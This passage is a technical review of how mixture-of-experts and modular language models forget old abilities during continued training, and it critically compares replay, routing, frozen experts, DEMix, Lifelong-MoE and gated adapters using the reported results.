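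Both models replayed English throughout training, so the apparent advantage of sparse routing in this experiment is what modularity adds to replay. A fifth of the training text, about 1.2 billion tokens, was English. When Shen and colleagues left it out, adding Vietnamese modules lowered English performance by 7.1 points instead of 1.4.

Dense models with replay can also avoid a 3.5-point loss. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* reports that Llama-style models trained with replay on 100 billion tokens per language learned several languages without forgetting. GPT-Neo may have done worse because of its learning rate. Shen and colleagues list a single rate for these runs, $3 \times 10^{-4}$, which was the peak rate in their modular model's pretraining. Lin and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting in dense models by fine-tuning them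 at a lower rate, but the ModuleFormer paper gives no results for GPT-Neo at any other rate.

Besides its modularity, the modular model stores about 50% more weights than the other model and uses the unusual attention described above. In a shorter pretraining run, replacing that attention with a standard kind worsened the modular model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.5 to 19.9. Any of these differences could have produced a gap of 2.7 points.

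After full training, the dense model scores 75.1 on English in both the German and the Vietnamese run, and the modular model scores 80.1 in both. The version with new modules scores 79.5 in both. Only the LoRA scores differ between the runs. Three exact matches would be a strange coincidence for such different languages, so one column of the table may repeat the other. If so, the comparison rests on one English measurement per model.

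### Models matched for computation

Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, ran a much better controlled comparison. They trained five models from scratch on the same text: a dense transformer with 570 million weights and four MoE models that do about the same computation per token but store about 2 billion weights. Two of the MoE models, called "switch" models, have 8 large experts per layer and use one per token. The other two, called "granular" models, have 31 small experts per layer and use three per token, plus one more expert that processes every token. In each pair, one model balances the load across experts with a penalty during training, and the other uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adjusts the routing probabilities directly.

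Each model was trained first on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then on 200 billion tokens of German web text or code. Replayed English counted toward the 200 billion, so a German run with 40% replay contained only 120 billion tokens of German. The table gives each model's loss on English text before the new training and how much it rose afterward.

| Model | English loss before | Rise after German, no replay | Rise after German, 40% replay | Rise after code, 30% replay |
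|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.881 | 1.147 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| Switch, Sinkhorn | 2.711 | 1.099 | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| Switch, penalty | 2.699 | 1.083 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| Granular, Sinkhorn | 2.664 | 1.037 | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| Granular, penalty | 2.653 | 1.032 | 0.037 | 0.046 |

Without replay, sparse routing gave almost no protection. English perplexity rose by a factor of 3.1 in the dense model and 2.8 in the best MoE model. With replay, the MoE models forgot up to 44% less than the dense model after fine-tuning on German, but little forgetting remained to prevent, because replay alone had cut the dense model's forgetting about seventeenfold.

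The paper's own forgetting scores for the run without replay favor the MoE models more than the table above does, with 1.399 for the dense model and 1.055 for the best MoE model. Each of the five scores is the model's final English loss minus 2.630, the loss of a different MoE model trained on English and code together. The MoE models started with lower English loss, and subtracting the same number from every model counts that advantage as resistance to forgetting. The table above subtracts each model's own starting loss instead.

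The MoE models showed no advantage on benchmarks. Thérien and colleagues tested all five models on ten English benchmarks of common sense, science, reading and mathematics. After training on German with 40% replay, the dense model's average score fell by 1.0 point and the MoE models' averages fell by 0.6 to 1.4. After training on code, the dense model's average didn't fall, while the MoE averages fell by 0.1 to 1.1. These changes are measured from the checkpoint where the new training began. The paper's summary table lists higher starting scores because it uses versions of the models whose learning rate had been lowered at the end of pretraining.

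The MoE models performed better overall than the dense one, both before and after the new training. They also ended with a lower loss on German (without replay, 1.03 for the best MoE model and 1.28 for the dense one), so their lower forgetting was not a result of learning less. Thérien and colleagues think the small advantage in forgetting probably comes from the larger number of total weights, but they did not test this by training a dense model with 2 billion weights.

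The routers' behaviour helps explain why the protection was so weak. Thérien and colleagues tracked the share of tokens that went to the busiest expert in each layer. When the text switched from English to German, the penalty-balanced routers briefly overloaded some experts, then returned to nearly even use within 500 of about 95,000 steps. The penalty is meant to keep use even because an overloaded expert slows down the hardware. But if purely German text uses all 31 experts about equally, training on it changes all of them.

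### How routing changes during training

Thérien and colleagues also compared each model's routing decisions before and after the new training. In the granular model with the penalty, the share of decisions that stayed the same was 10 to 15 percentage points lower without replay than with 40% replay, and routing changed most in the first few layers. The run whose routing changed most also forgot most. With only three runs to compare, this could mean that rerouting causes forgetting or that a big shift in the data causes both.

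Routing can also change a great deal without hurting a model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a large MoE model, describes a reinforcement learning run with a trainable router. In 20 steps, the busiest expert in one layer went from 6 to 16 times the average load, and the share of nearly idle experts rose from 0.5% to 22%. When the developers restored the original router and kept all the other weights, the load returned almost to its original balance and the benchmark scores didn't change. They kept the router frozen from then on.

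*Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of routing over a long training run. They continued pretraining OLMoE on 35 billion tokens drawn evenly from seven languages, including English. OLMoE has about 7 billion weights, uses about 1 billion per token, and had already been trained on about 5 trillion tokens of mostly English text.

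Before balanced training, OLMoE sent English tokens to a wide range of experts and mostly sent tokens from the other six languages to a narrower group that those languages shared. After this training, the other languages used more experts, and routing in the early and middle layers depended little on the language. Khandelwal and colleagues had expected each language's routing to become more distinctive, but this happened only in the final layers.

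The router seems to respond more to tokens than to languages as such. Hindi and Marathi share over 90% of their tokens and use very similar experts. English and Dutch are related but share only about 9%, and their routing is quite different. Across all the pairs, token overlap predicted similar routing better than grammar, sound system, language family or geography did. This fits the observation by Shazeer and colleagues that experts specialise by syntax and meaning. A medical paper and a news story share most of their common words, so much of their text might well go to the same experts.

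*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found a similar pattern in finished models, with language-specific experts in the early and late layers and shared ones in the middle. It also found that the experts specialising in mathematics or medicine were completely separate from those specialising in languages, so some domains do have their own experts. However, an expert that specialises in medicine may still process plenty of other text, and later training can change the shared middle layers.

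OLMoE lost very little English ability on general text. Its English perplexity rose from 12.48 to 13.36, and its score on a grammar test fell from 98.1% to 97.7%. Khandelwal and colleagues describe the damage to English as slight. But on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, its English score fell from 59% to 39%. Each question has four options, so by the guessing correction given earlier, the share of answers the model really knew fell from about 45% to 19%. English comprehension fell this much even though about one document in seven was English throughout training. None of the other six languages gained more than 5.5 points on the same test. No dense model went through the same training, so we can't tell whether one would have lost more. The results do show that a model can lose a lot even with both sparse routing and a moderate amount of replay, and that a small rise in perplexity can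 accompany a large loss of comprehension.

### The case against attention

Chen and colleagues argue that the problem starts before the router. A transformer layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each may pick up a different kind of information. The layer combines their outputs into one vector, and the router has to choose experts based on that vector.

Chen and colleagues examined this vector in a sparse version of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights. Linear classifiers could predict the text's domain and stance from it, as well as how common the token is and its position in the sequence. When the researchers blanked out one head at a time, they found that each kind of information depended mainly on a few heads, and that these heads differed for each kind. So a router that makes one choice per token has to trade off unrelated signals.

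Chen and colleagues call each combination of the four values a composition. An example would be a rare token near the start of a sentence that favours raising interest rates. They then measured the average gradient for each composition. Two random halves of the same composition gave gradients in nearly the same direction, while different compositions gave gradients that were nearly perpendicular. An expert that serves many compositions therefore receives many unrelated updates. To count how many it serves, they use the effective composition number:

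$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c p(c)^2}$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of the expert's old-task tokens that have composition $c$. An expert that sees only one composition has an $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of 1. If it sees four in equal shares, the number is 4, and if the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is about 1.9. The average was well above 1 in every layer, and experts with higher numbers showed larger increases in loss on the old tasks after further training.

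The correlation is interesting, but the explanation has a gap. By the inner-product rule for small steps given earlier, perpendicular gradients should do almost no harm. The harm has to come from conflicting pairs that don't show up in the averages, or from the build-up of effects that the rule leaves out. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem linking higher $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ to more forgetting, but it takes the harm as a premise by assuming that, for compositions the update doesn't happen to suit, the old loss rises by at least a fixed amount with some minimum probability. Under the theorem's other assumptions, a single step can lower a loss by as much as it can raise it, so the theorem guarantees forgetting only if that probability is above one half. Nearly perpendicular gradients give no reason to expect a probability that high.

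To fix this, they route each part of the vector separately. The layer cuts the vector into slices, one per head. Each slice has its own router and small set of experts, and the layer adds up the experts' outputs. With 8 slices and 4 experts for each, the layer stores 32 experts but has $4^8$, or 65,536, possible combinations.

Chen and colleagues tested it on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes judging stance in Chinese posts and in statements on monetary policy, summarising meetings, completing Python code, answering science questions and simplifying German news. All the methods below keep a Qwen3 model frozen and train only small low-rank additions. The first uses a single LoRA for all eight tasks, and EWC and GEM (the gradient check of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato) add their protections to it. O-LoRA has no router but discourages overlap between each new task's update and earlier ones.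 The other two methods use routing. One sends each token to one of four low-rank experts, and the other is the new per-head design. The table gives the average score after the last task and the BWT, both in points.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B: score | Qwen3-0.6B: BWT | Qwen3-8B: score | Qwen3-8B: BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared LoRA | 29.5 | −19.0 | 54.0 | −7.3 |
| EWC | 35.5 | −12.3 | 54.5 | −7.5 |
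| GEM | 35.7 | −12.4 | 54.3 | −6.4 |
| O-LoRA | 43.4 | −8.1 | 56.7 | −5.4 |
| Routed low-rank experts | 37.8 | −11.2 | 55.1 | −5.5 |
| Per-head routing | 46.7 | −4.5 | 56.9 | −5.1 |

On the small model, ordinary routing cut the single LoRA's forgetting from 19.0 points to 11.2. But O-LoRA, which has no routing, cut it to 8.1 and had a higher average score, and only per-head routing did better than O-LoRA. On the larger model, the gaps nearly closed. Per-head routing had 0.3 points less forgetting than O-LoRA and scored 0.2 points higher, differences too small to mean much.

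Per-head routing has many more combinations to choose from than a model with four experts, and this alone might explain its advantage. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the ordinary routed model 26 experts and letting it choose five, which allows 65,780 combinations, and by matching the number of weights. Its BWT on the small model improved only from −11.2 to −9.3, still well behind per-head routing. But most of the remaining difference in average score comes from the monetary policy task, where per-head routing scored 67.3 and the 26-expert model 40.5. On the other seven tasks, the two were within five points of each other, and each scored higher on some.

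Task order also matters a lot. In one of three alternative orders, per-head routing forgot more than twice as much as in the original order (BWT −9.6), though still less than ordinary routing (−18.3).

Even if per-head routing works, the explanation in terms of combinations may be wrong, because weights belong to experts and each combination shares its experts with many others. With four experts per head and one chosen per token, each expert still handles about a quarter of the tokens, as in the four-expert model. Tokens on two different paths, out of the 65,536 possible, can share seven of their eight experts, and training on one token changes all seven.

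The main limitation of these results, as a test of whether experts confine overwriting, is the kind of model used. Small experts were attached to a frozen dense model, whose weights hold everything it learned in pretraining. The results therefore concern forgetting among eight recently learned tasks. They don't show what happens in a model such as OLMoE, where the experts store the original knowledge and fine-tuning can change all of them.

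### Choosing which experts may change

If the router does not keep domains apart by itself, developers can choose which experts each domain may change. Khandelwal and colleagues tried this in a second stage of training, when they taught their seven-language model one further language at a time. For each new language, they picked a related one that the model already knew, such as Finnish for Estonian. They then trained only the routers in the last two layers and the experts in those layers that the related language used more than any other language did.

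Training the selected experts on 300 million tokens raised the average score on grammar tests in the six new languages from 76.9% to 78.7%. Also training five experts per layer that all the languages use heavily raised it to 83.6%, and training every weight raised it to 89.7%. Training more language-specific experts instead of the shared ones gave only 77.7%, so the improvement came from training the shared experts. To learn a new language well, the model had to change weights that the old languages depend on.

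Khandelwal and colleagues also measured what the model forgot when they trained it on 800 million tokens per language. The table compares full fine-tuning with training the selected and shared experts. The first two columns of numbers give the average change, in points, across the seven languages the model already knew, and the last two give the gain in the new language.

| New language | Old languages, full training | Old languages, selected experts | Gain, full training | Gain, selected experts |
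|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | −1.4 | −0.4 | 14.5 | 4.6 |
| Estonian | −2.5 | −0.8 | 29.4 | 15.5 |
| Marathi | −1.8 | −12.4 | 20.6 | 10.6 |
| Slovak | −1.3 | −0.4 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| Ukrainian | −1.0 | −0.5 | 12.3 | 2.8 |
| Urdu | −1.0 | −0.4 | 13.4 | 9.1 |

For five of the six languages, restricting the training cut forgetting by half or more, but it also cut learning by about a third to three quarters, so some of the protection probably comes from learning less. Training on the sixth, Marathi, lowered scores in Russian by 24.9 points and in Czech by 19.6, although neither language is close to Marathi. One possible reason is that Marathi had few experts of its own. When Khandelwal and colleagues raised the threshold for counting an expert as language-specific, none qualified for Marathi, so most of the learning may have happened in the experts that all the languages share.

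The results for full training give weak evidence that forgetting can be local even when all the weights can change. In five of the six cases, the old language that lost the most was a close relative of the new one. Finnish lost 10.2 points after training on Estonian, and Hindi lost 7.4 after Marathi. Related languages share experts in the last layers, as the premise would predict. They also share tokens, and therefore embeddings, so a dense model might show the same pattern.

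*Dynamic Expert Specialization* (2025) proposes a fuller version of the same idea, called DES-MoE, for MoE models that have to learn several domains. It keeps a table of how strongly each expert is associated with each domain and uses it to mask gradients. If an expert belongs to code, for example, the training step on a medical batch leaves that expert alone. The training has three stages:

1. In the warm-up, the router and all the experts can change, and the table starts to fill in.
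2. In the second stage, only the router and the experts relevant to each domain can change.
3. In the last stage, the router is frozen too, and training continues only on each domain's own experts.

DES-MoE also replaces the original router with a small neural network. It trains this network on the new tasks and distills the original router into it, which should limit how much the routing of old inputs to experts changes.

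The masks add no weights, and they enforce the separation that a balancing penalty works against. They give no protection during the warm-up, when training can change every expert, so the length of that stage matters. After that, they protect an old ability only if the experts it relies on belong to another domain. If medical text and general English both rely on an expert, it will be on the list for medicine, and the medical training will change it.

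## Adding a new expert while the old ones stay frozen

In DES-MoE, training can still change any expert that the old and new domains share. Developers can prevent this by freezing the whole model, adding an expert for the new domain and training only that expert. The strongest version of the argument for modularity is that a model extended this way cannot forget anything.

### When forgetting is impossible

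If an old input goes through exactly the same calculations after the extension as before, the output is identical. Two conditions guarantee this:

1. Every weight that old inputs use keeps its value. This includes the embeddings, attention, normalisation and output layer as well as the old experts.
2. Every old input takes its old path. In each layer it reaches the same experts, in the same proportions, and no new part adds anything to the result.

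Bappy, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision–Language Learning*, state the argument formally for a model that matches medical images with text. Each kind of image, such as an X-ray or a CT scan, has its own expert, which is chosen by a label supplied with the image. They froze everything else and added experts for two kinds of eye image. Retrieval of matching images and texts improved by 15.0 and 9.3 points, with no measured loss on the earlier tasks they checked. They attribute the guarantee to the unchanged computation paths and not to routing alone. Their setting is easier than text, though, because a hospital knows which machine took an image, while text often arrives without a label.

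If the shared layers keep training, the old experts still compute the same function but receive different vectors, so their outputs change anyway. If the path changes, the damage depends on how much the new expert contributes. Suppose a layer used to output $h$ for some old input, and the router now gives a new expert a share $w$ while the old experts' shares shrink in proportion. The output moves by

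$$w\,\big(E_{new}(x) - h\big)$$

Adding the new expert leaves the output unchanged only if its share $w$ is zero or its output is exactly $h$, the output before it was added. A softmax over all the experts never gives a share of exactly zero. A router that keeps only the top few experts can give the new one a share of zero, but it may also start sending old inputs to the new expert, which is routing drift.

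Many designs add a new part that initially leaves the model's output unchanged. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) describes one for dense models, which duplicates weights in the feed-forward layers, adjusts the next step so that the output stays the same, and then trains only the new weights. Once training starts, the new weights act on every input, so the output is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) makes the same criticism of LLaMA Pro, which adds new transformer blocks to a frozen model. It also notes that progressive networks, an older design, preserve their frozen parts exactly but need a task label at inference to choose the path.

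A frozen dense model can meet both conditions without a mixture of experts if it has a separate LoRA for each domain and something selects the right LoRA or none. In a test on four domains, *CRMA* (2026) reports that loss drifted by −0.1% for a small dense model with one LoRA per domain, compared with +225% when a single LoRA learned all four in turn.

### DEMix and its domain labels

Gururangan and colleagues built DEMix on eight large collections of mostly English text: news sentences, news articles, computer science papers, medical papers, court opinions, web pages, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. They replaced every feed-forward network in a transformer with eight experts, one per collection. During training, all of a document's tokens go to the expert for its source, while the attention layers and embeddings are shared and trained on all eight domains. In early tests, alternating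 expert layers with ordinary shared ones made results worse, especially in the domains whose vocabulary overlapped least with the others. The largest model stores 7.0 billion weights and uses 1.3 billion of them for a document from one domain.

At inference, the source may be unknown, so DEMix estimates it with Bayes' rule:

$$p(D = j \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid D = j)\,p(D = j)}{\sum_{i} p(x \mid D = i)\,p(D = i)}$$

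Here $x$ is the text so far, $p(x \mid D=j)$ is the probability that the model gives this text when it uses only expert $j$, and $p(D=j)$ is the prior probability of domain $j$. For example, a model might have a medical expert and a news expert with equal priors. If the medical expert gives the first three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 0.10. If the news expert gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the product is 0.03. The probability that the text is medical is then 0.10/0.13, or about 77%. Each layer weights the experts' outputs by these probabilities, so the model has to run all the experts instead of one.

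Estimating the priors instead of setting them equal lowered average perplexity from 18.7 to 17.0 on eight domains that the largest model had never seen. Gururangan and colleagues estimated the priors beforehand from about 100,000 tokens of each domain and used these estimates in their later experiments. Estimating them requires a sample of the text that the model is about to process.

### Adding eight domains

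To add a domain, DEMix goes through three steps:

1. It processes a sample of the new text and finds the old expert with the highest probability.
2. It copies that expert in every layer.
3. It trains only the copies on the new domain.

The expert for COVID-19 research papers, for example, started as a copy of the medical expert, and the one for out-of-copyright books started as a copy of the web-text expert. Each new expert trained for up to an hour on eight GPUs. For comparison, the researchers also continued training dense models on the new domains, changing all their weights, and these models' perplexity on the old domains kept rising.

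The table gives the change in average perplexity, so negative numbers are improvements. The DEMix figures compare the model before and after it received all eight new experts.

| Weights used per domain | Dense, old domains | Dense, new domains | DEMix, old domains | DEMix, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | +70% | −55% | −1% | −25% |
| 350 million | +21% | −47% | −1% | −23% |
| 760 million | +17% | −38% | −1% | −22% |
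| 1.3 billion | +21% | −44% | 0% | −26% |

In the largest DEMix model, perplexity fell from 17.0 to 12.5 on the new domains and stayed at 13.4 on the old ones. DEMix forgot less than the dense models, but the dense models seem to have learned more. The comparison is rough, because the dense figures average the percentage changes from adapting to one domain at a time. The smaller dense models also started with higher perplexity on the new domains, so they had more room to improve. DEMix did better than the dense model on COVID-19 papers and language-processing papers, both close to a domain it already had, and nearly matched it on books. One would expect this if a new expert can learn only what the frozen layers around it support. The dense models were also trained without replay, which protects old abilities with little extra training, so the 17% to 70% losses come from models with no protection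 against forgetting.

Gururangan and colleagues write that forgetting is impossible because the original model does not change. This is true of the weights, and of the outputs if old text uses only the eight old experts with their old probabilities. In the experiment with 16 experts, however, the new experts could also contribute to old text, so the outputs could change. Averaged across model sizes, perplexity on the old domains fell by 2.4% for medical papers, 2% for Reddit and 1.8% for news articles. Bayes' rule makes harm unlikely, because it gives little weight to an expert that predicts the text badly, but it does not rule harm out.

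### Where the domain knowledge sits

Freezing the shared layers is reasonable only if a new domain can be learned mostly in its expert. Gururangan and colleagues tested where DEMix stores knowledge by switching off one expert at a time in their smallest model and measuring perplexity on that expert's domain. They compared the result with models trained from scratch with books in place of that domain.

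| Domain | All experts | Its expert switched off | Never trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, switching off the expert removed about five sixths of the gain from training on the domain. The rest is presumably in the shared layers, and the researchers warn that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has lost the content.

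Switching off an expert shows that the model needs it, but not that the expert holds the knowledge on its own. During training, the shared layers adapted to working with all eight experts. On web pages and news articles, the model with that domain's expert switched off did worse than a model that had never seen the domain, so switching off an expert does more than remove knowledge. The shared layers also learned from all eight domains at once, so they may suit a new collection of English papers much better than a new language. None of the eight domains added later was a new language.

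### Freezing the experts but not the layers around them

Chen, Zhou and colleagues at Google (2023) tried a much larger change of domain in *Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts*. They trained a model on English web pages and Wikipedia, then on text in other languages, then on conversations from social media. In their method, Lifelong-MoE, a learned router picks two experts per token. Each new stage adds experts and freezes the old ones, along with the parts of the router that score them. The embeddings, attention and ordinary feed-forward layers continue to train because every stage needs them.

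This breaks the same-weights condition, so Lifelong-MoE adds a KL penalty like the one Marek and colleagues used. They applied theirs to text resembling the old data, but Lifelong-MoE applies it to the new text, so nothing directly constrains the model's predictions on English web pages while it learns from other languages.

A small version shows how little the frozen experts contributed. The researchers scored it on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, after all three stages. When the number of experts grew from 4 to 8 to 16, with no penalty, the scores were:

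| What was frozen | TriviaQA score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.90 |
| Old experts only | 6.39 |
| Old router scores only | 6.82 |
| Old experts and router scores | 6.98 |

Freezing both gained 0.08 points over freezing nothing. A model that stayed at four experts, froze nothing and used the penalty scored 6.96. All these scores are low and the gaps may be noise, but there is no sign here that freezing experts helps much while the layers feeding them keep changing.

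The large version stores 22 billion weights and uses 1.9 billion of them per token. The two comparison models are dense, with 1.7 billion weights each. One is trained with a penalty for changing its weights, and the other replays old text as a quarter of its training data. Translation is scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

| Model | TriviaQA after stage 1 | TriviaQA after stage 3 | Translation after stage 2 | Translation after stage 3 |
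|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, weight penalty | 25.2 | 13.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 |
| Dense, replay | 25.2 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| Lifelong-MoE | 33.7 | 20.2 | 22.6 | 19.2 |

Lifelong-MoE kept its translation ability far better than either dense model. On TriviaQA it lost 40% of its score, compared with 49% and 44% for the dense models, which Chen and colleagues count as less forgetting. But it lost more points, 13.4 compared with 12.2 and about 11, and finished ahead mainly because its initial score was higher. A sparse model with a fixed number of experts finished even higher on TriviaQA, at 21.8, but scored only 7.0 on translation. Chen and colleagues think it did better on TriviaQA because it had more experts during the first stage.

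### Experts beside a frozen backbone

Other designs freeze the entire original model and add new weights beside it. Because the original weights don't change, any forgetting has to come from a change in the path that inputs take through the model.

Schafhalter, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Domain Adaptation of Language Models Using Modular Experts*, use experts that are small stacks of whole transformer layers, with their own attention. Their system, called MoDE, cuts a frozen 18-layer model into three blocks and runs a two-layer expert alongside each. A gate then mixes the outputs:

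$$y = \alpha_0\, f_{frozen}(x) + \sum_j \alpha_j\, E_j(x)$$

The shares $\alpha$ come from a softmax, so the frozen model's share is always below 1. Every expert also runs for every token, so none of the sparse model's savings apply. The researchers trained one expert on code and one on mathematics, combined them, and trained briefly on both subjects. They measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly.

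| Method | Weights | Maths | Code | English literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.58 billion | 77.2% | 67.9% | 48.0% |
| LoRA | 1.59 billion | 75.8% | 65.7% | 49.1% |
| MoDE, two experts | 2.38 billion | 77.5% | 67.8% | 49.5% |

MoDE matched full fine-tuning on the new subjects and scored about 1.5 points higher on English. The paper doesn't give the original model's English score, so we can't tell how much any method forgot. All the methods also used the same learning rate, which may have been a poor choice for full fine-tuning. In a separate test on code alone, LoRA scored higher than MoDE on English (48.6% against 48.0%) but lower on code (76.2% against 77.5%). MoDE kept improving with more training examples or weights, while LoRA levelled off. This makes MoDE better suited to learning a large new domain, regardless of its effect on the old ones.

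*Neutral Residues* (Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou, 2025) isolates the problem with the path. It starts from adapters, small feed-forward blocks added beside the frozen ones. Ordinary adapters run on every token, including old ones. The paper compares several methods of teaching French to an English model, each with 0% and 10% English in the training mix. All except full fine-tuning trained new weights amounting to 20% of the model. The table gives the prediction error on each language (lower is better). The paper calls these figures perplexities, but a perplexity can't be below 1, so they are probably losses.

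| Method | English, no replay | English, 10% replay | French, no replay | French, 10% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.663 | 0.663 | 1.175 | 1.175 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.755 | 0.758 |
| LoRA | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.814 | 0.818 |
| Ordinary adapters | 0.720 | 0.687 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Neutral residues | 0.684 | 0.668 | 0.790 | 0.793 |

Ordinary adapters forgot less than LoRA or full fine-tuning, but they still forgot, even though the old weights were frozen. Replaying 10% English data cut their forgetting of English by more than half, with almost no loss of performance in French.

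Neutral residues, the researchers' own method, puts a gate on each adapter and trains the gate to shut the adapter off for English. The gate applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so unlike a softmax it can remove the adapter's contribution completely. During training on English text, an extra penalty pushes the adapter's output towards zero. With replay, English error rose by 0.005, about a fifth of the rise with ordinary adapters. Most of that improvement came from the gate and the initialisation of the new weights, and the penalty added only a little. When the new weights grew from 5% to 50% of the model, French error fell from 0.849 to 0.761 and English error stayed within 0.002.

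Signe Talla and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning at four learning rates in this experiment, which gave it a fairer chance than most experiments do. At the lowest rate, the English error was 0.678, close to that of neutral residues, but the French error was 0.963, far worse than the 0.793 of neutral residues. Raising the rate improved French and damaged English. A longer run at a low rate might have narrowed the gap, but no setting they tried matched neutral residues on both languages. Adding capacity and controlling when it acts therefore seems to work better than careful fine-tuning, at least for a new language. The method still needs some text resembling the old data to train the gate well.

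### Whether isolation blocks transfer

A method that guarantees old outputs can't change also prevents them from improving. DEMix got better at medical papers after the extension only because new experts, probably the one for COVID-19 research, could contribute to its predictions on those papers. New domains can still benefit from old ones under full isolation, since a new expert can start as a copy of an old one and build on the frozen layers.

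Liu, Nguyen and Salim argue that when a method adds an expert for each task and then freezes it, the model becomes a collection of separate specialists that does poorly on tasks it has never seen. Their alternative, CP-MoE, keeps a fixed pool of eight low-rank experts beside a frozen model and lets later tasks change them. Before each task, it trains a temporary expert on a small sample and then discards it. The router favours the permanent experts whose outputs most resemble the temporary expert's. CP-MoE also uses the temporary expert to estimate each weight's importance, by adding up how much the weight's movements lowered the loss. A penalty then discourages later changes to important weights, much as in EWC.

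CP-MoE measures importance on the temporary expert's weights and applies it to the weights in the same positions in the permanent experts. This step is hard to justify because the inner dimensions of a low-rank expert have no fixed order, so weights in the same position can have different functions in different experts.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a sequence of eight language tasks and then tested it on seven others without further training. GainLoRA, the main comparison, adds a new LoRA for each task, freezes the earlier ones and uses a gate to combine them. Its two versions differ in how they keep the new weights from interfering with the old ones. Liu and colleagues measured forgetting as the average drop from a task's best score to its final one.

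| Method | Seen tasks, order 1 | Forgetting, order 1 | Unseen tasks, order 1 | Seen tasks, order 2 | Forgetting, order 2 | Unseen tasks, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GainLoRA (InfLoRA) | 45.6 | 0.6 | 27.8 | 47.3 | 0.5 | 30.9 |
| GainLoRA (O-LoRA) | 49.6 | 1.7 | 33.8 | 51.5 | 0.6 | 33.6 |
| CP-MoE | 50.8 | 1.3 | 35.8 | 50.6 | 1.2 | 35.9 |

CP-MoE transferred better to unseen tasks than the stronger GainLoRA version in both orders, by about two points on average, but the results varied widely by task. In the first order, CP-MoE scored 70 against 55 on classifying the sentiment of tweets but 30 against 47 on answering science questions. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the weaker results to the scoring, which rewards shared words. In one example, the reference is "asthma attacks", so the wrong answer "heart attacks" gets credit and the answer "strokes" gets none. The same flaw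 could equally have inflated the scores on which CP-MoE did better.

These results give the objection some support, but isolation seems to do little harm and to prevent little forgetting. GainLoRA (InfLoRA), which forgot least in both orders, was also the weakest on unseen tasks. Training CP-MoE's temporary expert for 30,000 tokens instead of 10,000 led to the same trade-off. The score on unseen tasks rose from 35.8 to 36.9, but the average net loss on earlier tasks grew from 0.6 points to 2.8.

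## How the router can bring forgetting back

A frozen expert keeps everything it learned, but the model still forgets if the router stops sending that expert the right text. In designs that add experts beside frozen ones, the router has to learn not to use the new experts on old inputs, usually while training only on new text. Training therefore doesn't directly enforce the third premise of the case for modularity, that old inputs keep reaching the old experts.

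### How a new expert takes over old text

A typical router gives each expert a row of weights $a$ and scores a token with the inner product $a \cdot x$, where $x$ is the token's vector. To see how this goes wrong, suppose a layer runs the two best-scoring experts and each token's vector has only two numbers. An English token has the vector (1, 0.5) and a Vietnamese token has (0.5, 1). These vectors overlap, as those of real text do.

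The layer starts with two experts, whose rows are (2, 0) and (1, 0). On the English token they score 2.0 and 1.0, which gives them shares of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose expert 1 adds 4 points to the score of the correct next word and expert 2 adds 2. The layer then adds 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 2, or about 3.5 points. A rival word has 3.0, so the model predicts the correct word.

We now add a third expert, freeze everything else and train on Vietnamese. The new expert's row in the router, $a$, starts at zero. Whenever using the new expert more would lower the loss, a training step adds a multiple of the current token's vector $x$ to the row, because the gradient of $a \cdot x$ with respect to $a$ is $x$. After a while the row might be 1.5 × (0.5, 1) = (0.75, 1.5).

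On the Vietnamese token the new expert scores about 1.9, well above the old experts' 1.0 and 0.5, as intended. But on the English token it scores 0.75 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5, which beats expert 2. The shares are now 0.62 for expert 1 and 0.38 for the new expert. Suppose the new expert, which has never seen English, takes 1 point away from the correct word. The layer then adds 0.62 × 4 − 0.38 × 1, or about 2.1 points, to the correct word. The rival word wins, so the model has forgotten something even though no old weight changed.

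The row (−1, 2) would be better, because the new expert would then score 1.5 on the Vietnamese token and 0 on the English one. Training on Vietnamese alone won't produce this row, since every step adds or subtracts a multiple of a Vietnamese vector. If the training text included some English, steps on English tokens would subtract multiples of the English vector whenever the new expert made the predictions worse, and the row would turn towards (−1, 2). Adding a little old text can therefore help a router a lot.

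Old experts can also lose influence even when the router still selects them. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out that adding experts changes old routing because the scores are normalised over a larger set. ModuleFormer, for instance, applies the softmax to all the experts before the router picks the best few. If the new expert in the example scored only 0.75, the layer would leave it out, but the shares of the two old experts would add up to 0.83 instead of 1.

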